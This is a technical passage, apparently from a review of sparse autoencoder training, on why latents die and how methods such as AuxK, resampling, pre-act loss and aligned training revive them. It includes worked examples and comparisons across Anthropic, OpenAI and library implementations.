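The low death rate did not last as Anthropic moved to larger SAEs. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, described three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They followed the method in the April note and again counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens:

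| Latents | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest SAE had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. The April note had reported no problems with SAEs of up to several million latents, yet more than a third of the latents in the 4-million SAE were dead. By the arithmetic of the January note, each live latent in the largest SAE took nearly three times as much compute as it would have if no latents had died. Ghost gradients would have taken less compute if they had worked at that size, but Anthropic's early tests on larger language models had not been encouraging.

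Templeton and colleagues do not explain the dead latents, saying only that better training procedures may reduce their number. Another of their findings suggests that some of these latents fire rarely rather than never. They looked for latents that represent particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that an SAE had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. In the largest SAE, that is about once in 12 million tokens. A latent that fired that rarely would have a 43% chance of not firing during a 10-million-token test.

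However, rarity cannot explain most of the dead latents in the middle SAE. The corresponding frequency there is about once in 2.7 million tokens, and a latent that fired that often would have less than a 3% chance of not firing in the test.

Short training is another possible cause of the dead latents. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for the largest SAE to minimize loss for a fixed amount of compute. At the compute budgets they tested, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, which leaves less data per latent in larger SAEs. They also reasoned that if each latent needs a fixed number of relevant examples, the data required grows in proportion to the number of latents. But they did not connect either point to the dead latents, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that longer training produced more dead latents.

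By January 2025, Anthropic was again using a loss aimed at inactive latents. Each latent in its SAEs had a learned threshold and fired only when its pre-activation exceeded it. The new "pre-act loss" added a small penalty whenever a latent stayed below its threshold. Unlike ghost gradients, it needed no second forward pass and did not use the residual. The team called it extremely helpful in reducing dead latents, but gave no figures.

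In the January 2025 recipe, Anthropic also multiplied the copied encoder weights by n/m at initialization, which stops the initial reconstruction from growing with the number of latents. It then set each latent's bias so that about 10,000 latents fired on each input at the start of training, which it considered important for avoiding dead latents. It also increased the sparsity penalty over the whole run instead of the first 5%.

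## TopK autoencoders and the auxiliary loss

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe kept the L1 penalty but introduced it gradually. OpenAI's June 2024 paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with an SAE that sets the number of active latents directly. It also described an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that revives latents that have stopped firing.

### The TopK rule

Leo Gao's team at OpenAI took the rule from the k-sparse autoencoder, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced in 2013. The SAE computes every latent's pre-activation, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

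f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

The decoder is unchanged, and the loss is just L = ‖x − x̂‖². The researcher chooses k, so there is no coefficient λ to tune. The team's code also applies a ReLU, but this makes almost no difference because the k largest values are nearly always positive. At the same L0, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs, and the gap grew with the number of latents.

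For example, take k = 2, zero biases, the input x = (3, 2, 1) and four latents:

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Pre-activation | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 |

The reconstruction is (3, 2, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 1) and a loss of 1. Latent 3 points exactly along the residual and has a positive pre-activation. In a ReLU SAE it would fire and reduce the squared error to 0.25, but here it ranks third, so its activation is zero.

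When a latent ranks in the top k, the gradient for its encoder vector is −2(d·r)(x − b_d). This gradient has no λ term because there is no L1 penalty, so any positive overlap with the residual is enough for the latent to grow.

Latents can still die, because a latent outside the top k gets no gradient. If it never ranks high enough, it cannot learn, even if its pre-activation is always positive. In the extreme case, the same k latents rank highest on every input. Simon and colleagues calculate that 99.2% of latents would then be dead in an autoencoder with k = 64 and 8,192 latents.

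### How AuxK works

AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE has missed. On each input, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual r = x − x̂.
2. Among the latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, select the k_aux with the highest pre-activations on this input.
3. Add up their decoder vectors, weighted by their activations, to get an estimate r̂ of the residual.
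4. Compute the auxiliary loss L_aux = ‖r − r̂‖².
5. Train on the total loss L + α L_aux.

The usual coefficient α is 1/32. The team set k_aux to a power of two near half the input dimension (512 for GPT-2 Small) and found that training was not very sensitive to either setting. They also normalized the auxiliary loss separately for each token, because the size of the residual changes during training. On the rare occasions when the auxiliary loss was NaN in large runs, the code set it to zero to keep the run from collapsing.

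In the example above, suppose latents 3 and 4 are dead and k_aux is 1. AuxK selects latent 3, which gives r̂ = (0, 0, 0.5) and an auxiliary loss of 0.25. Before weighting by α, the gradient of this loss with respect to the latent's pre-activation is −2 d·(r − r̂) = −1, so training raises the pre-activation.

Suppose training on many such inputs lengthens latent 3's encoder vector to (0, 0, 1). The latent still ranks third on x, but on the input (2, 1, 1.5) its pre-activation is now 1.5 instead of 0.75. That moves it from third place to second, so it fires, and the loss on that input falls from 2.25 to 1. From then on, the latent also gets gradients from the main loss.

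Gao's team describe AuxK as similar to ghost gradients, but it neither uses an exponential nor rescales the dead latents' output to a fixed length. It also reuses the SAE's existing pre-activations, so it adds only about 10% to the compute, whereas ghost gradients roughly doubled it.

### AuxK compared with resampling

| | Resampling (2023) | AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Four resets in the first tenth of the run | Every training step |
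| Latents treated | All dead latents at each reset | The k_aux highest-ranked dead latents on each input |
| Method | Overwrites weights with a copy of one badly reconstructed input | Adds a gradient toward the residual, averaged over many inputs |
| Effect on the loss | Spikes after each reset | No sudden jump, since the weights change gradually |
| Direct cost | Computing the loss on 819,200 inputs per reset | About 10% more compute |

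AuxK is less disruptive than resampling because the dead latents' output r̂ is not part of the main reconstruction x̂. A revived latent affects x̂ only once it ranks in the top k, and it then replaces another latent, so L0 stays the same. In a ReLU SAE, by contrast, a reset latent with zero bias fires on many inputs at first.

The timing of the last reset is important. Sam Marks trained the SAEs released with *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* (2023) for 100,000 steps and reset dead latents every 30,000, so the last reset came at step 90,000. Some of the finished SAEs had a cluster of latents that fired very often. Marks speculated, with very low confidence, that the latents from the last reset had not had enough time to become selective.

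Resampling needs less direct computation. Its four loss measurements cover about 3.3 million inputs in a run of 8.2 billion, or 0.04%. The extra training needed to recover from each reset takes more computation than these measurements. After replacing resampling with ghost gradients, Bloom cut the training data for the GPT-2 Small SAEs from 1 billion tokens to 300 million. However, according to a later correction to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the ghost gradient code had a bug, and using fewer latents had also reduced the number of dead ones.

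### OpenAI's ablations

Gao's team tested their remedies on GPT-2 Small, using an SAE with about 2 million latents and k = 32. They counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens, which is only about 76 training steps at their usual batch size of 131,072 tokens. With no remedy, up to 90% of latents were dead.

The team attributes most of the improvement to the combined effect of AuxK and matched initialization, which starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as Anthropic had also done. With either or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. The team plots these runs but does not state how many latents each change kept alive. They also report that AuxK eliminates almost all dead latents by the end of training, but their standard setup also included matched initialization. In a separate test with about 131,000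 latents, matched initialization substantially improved reconstruction.

OpenAI's largest SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. At the end of training, 7% of its latents were dead. By the same measure, 35% of latents were dead in Anthropic's SAE with 4.2 million latents, and 65% in its SAE with 33.6 million. The two companies used different language models and amounts of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of AuxK. OpenAI also lacked the compute to train this SAE to convergence, and more training might have lowered its share of dead latents further.

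The densities of OpenAI's latents formed a single peak, with no sign of the ultralow density cluster that Bricken and colleagues had found. AuxK may be part of the reason, because a latent that fires less than about once in 10 million tokens counts as dead and AuxK starts training it again.

In the same paper, the ReLU baseline SAEs on GPT-2 Small used resampling, with four resets, and generally had no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs. These baselines also started with parallel encoder and decoder vectors, so resampling may not be the only reason. The team did not test AuxK and resampling on the same kind of SAE. For the GPT-4 baselines, they replaced resampling with Anthropic's method of gradually introducing the L1 penalty.

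### Where AuxK falls short

AuxK is much less effective on some vision and biology models. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of each model they studied, and in the worst cases at least 75% of latents were dead even with AuxK. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 25%, where it levelled off. Centring reduced it much further.

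AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents before computing r̂, so a latent with a negative pre-activation on every input adds nothing to r̂ and gets no gradient. This includes latent 4 in the example if its pre-activation is always negative. A large mean offset puts many latents in this state from the start. Ghost gradients avoided the problem by using an exponential instead of a ReLU.

AuxK can reach latents that have positive pre-activations but rank too low to enter the top k. In the researchers' synthetic experiments, many of these latents revived within about 200,000 steps even without AuxK, because the activations of the live latents shrank and left room in the top k. This shrinkage also killed some live latents by pushing their pre-activations below zero on every input, and AuxK's main benefit was to prevent these deaths. AuxK was less useful with a very large mean offset, because most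 of the dead latents then had negative pre-activations from the start, but in one such run it still brought the number of dead latents close to zero after about 800,000 steps.

AuxK also struggles when very few latents are active. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tested this in *SynthSAEBench*, using synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features and SAEs with 4,096 latents. They included two variants of TopK:

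- **BatchTopK** applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that an average of k latents fire per input but the number can vary. Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced it in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), where it reconstructed activations better than TopK did.
- **Matryoshka SAEs** have nested groups of latents, here the first 128, 512, 2,048 and all 4,096. Each group has to reconstruct the input on its own, which encourages the SAE to put common, general features in the first group.

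Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 15 to 45. At an L0 of 15, the number of dead latents rose for BatchTopK SAEs and even more for Matryoshka SAEs, although both used an auxiliary loss. Because these latents still fired occasionally, the researchers suspected that the SAEs were settling into poor local minima. AuxK may do little for such latents because it applies to a latent only while it counts as dead, and a single firing ends that status even if the latent has not become useful.

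The standard AuxK loss trains every dead latent on the residual of the full SAE, which causes an additional problem for Matryoshka SAEs. A dead latent among the first 128 has to help that small group reconstruct the input, and the group's residual is much larger than the full SAE's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore computed a separate auxiliary loss for each group. This reduced the number of dead latents and improved the SAEs, especially at low L0, but did not eliminate the problem.

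In the same benchmark, L1 SAEs had no trouble with dead latents as long as the penalty rose gradually over the first third of training. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time by how well each fits the residual, never had this problem. They also had the best reconstructions, but their latents matched the true features poorly, so keeping every latent alive does not ensure that they are useful.

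### Losses that raise pre-activations

Later methods can also act on latents with negative pre-activations. Anthropic's "pre-act loss" from January 2025 has the form

L_P = λ_P Σ ReLU(exp(t_i) − f_i) ‖d_i‖

where exp(t_i) is latent i's learned threshold. The coefficient λ_P is 3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 10 to 20 for the sparsity penalty. It has to be small because the loss applies whenever a latent is inactive, which is the case on nearly every input.

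The published formula uses f_i, the latent's output, which is zero whenever the latent is below its threshold. As written, the loss could lower an inactive latent's threshold but not raise its pre-activation. The loss's name suggests that Anthropic meant the pre-activation, in which case the loss pushes it up equally strongly however far it is below the threshold. The team had not extensively tested each choice in this recipe separately.

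The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs*, part of the documentation for its Overcomplete library, describes a simpler version. It averages the pre-activations of the latents that did not fire in the current batch, multiplies that average by a small coefficient, typically 0.0001 to 0.001, and subtracts the result from the loss. The guide warns against a larger coefficient and suggests reducing it to zero once the number of live latents is stable.

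The Kempner Institute's version ignores the residual, so it would push latents 3 and 4 in the earlier example up equally, even though latent 4 points opposite to what the reconstruction lacks. The main loss has to correct latent 4's direction once it fires.

### Aligned training

Michał Brzozowski and Neo Christopher Chung of Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw took a different approach in May 2026. Their method, aligned training, adds no loss for dead latents and never resets them. Instead, it requires each latent's encoder vector w and decoder vector d to satisfy w·d = 1 throughout training. It does so by training a free vector a and computing the encoder vector from it:

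w = a + ((1 − a·d)/‖d‖²) d

For example, if d = (0, 1) and a = (2, 0.5), then w = (2, 1), and w·d = 1.

This constraint followed measurements of w·d in existing SAEs. The values formed two groups, one of well-aligned latents and another near zero. Latents with low values tended to be harder to interpret, though the correlation was modest (0.32). A simple argument also supports the value 1. For a single latent without a bias to reconstruct an input x = cd exactly, its activation w·x must equal c, which requires w·d = 1.

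*Aligned Training* reports results for the language models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. With 4,096 latents and 50 million training tokens, almost no latents were dead, meaning that they never fired on the evaluation text, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs. The result also held for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and in a run of 500 million tokens. Reconstruction generally improved as well. Forcing the encoder to equal the transpose of the decoder throughout training, a stricter constraint, also reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

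Features can still die under the constraint, because a large negative bias, or a part of w perpendicular to d, can keep the pre-activation negative on every input. The evidence for the method is therefore the low death rate in these experiments, which cover only two language models and not the protein and vision models on which AuxK performs worst. The constraint also does not remove a large mean offset.

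### What training libraries offer

The *Training Sparse Autoencoders* guide for SAELens, an open-source library by Bloom, Chanin and others, now classes plain TopK and L1 SAEs as legacy architectures. It recommends BatchTopK, Matryoshka BatchTopK or JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, instead. The guide suggests Anthropic's pre-act loss for JumpReLU, and for L1 SAEs it advises raising the penalty slowly to avoid dead latents. It does not describe a resampling option.

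Version 6 of SAELens removed ghost gradients and adopted Anthropic's April 2024 initialization for the decoder. It also no longer lets users choose the starting value of b_d, which is always zero. Starting at zero suits language models with a small mean offset, but on models like ESM3 it omits the step that Simon and colleagues found most effective, unless the user centres the activations first.

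Anthropic's recipe seems to have been adopted as much for its ease of training as for its effect on dead latents. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* (2025), Google DeepMind's original method for JumpReLU SAEs needed about 2 billion tokens to work, while Anthropic's needed far fewer and also worked on toy models. The post gives no figures for dead latents.

Resampling is still available in dictionary_learning, the library that Brzozowski and Chung used. According to a copy of its README, *dictionary learning*, the library periodically resets dead latents if the user sets "resample_steps". SourcePulse's *dictionary_learning*, a profile of the library, lists resampling alongside the newer TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU architectures. Another library, whose README Ecosyste.ms has archived, offers AuxK, but its example command for Llama 3 8B turns AuxK off by setting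 its coefficient to zero.

Some recent research still tests resampling. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) examines whether separately trained SAEs learn the same decoder vectors, mainly on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. With resampling, the average similarity between matching vectors briefly rose to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level reached without resampling. The paper calls the early agreement an artifact of training. One possible explanation is that both SAEs reconstruct the same inputs badly at first, so their reset latents start as copies of similar inputs and then diverge.
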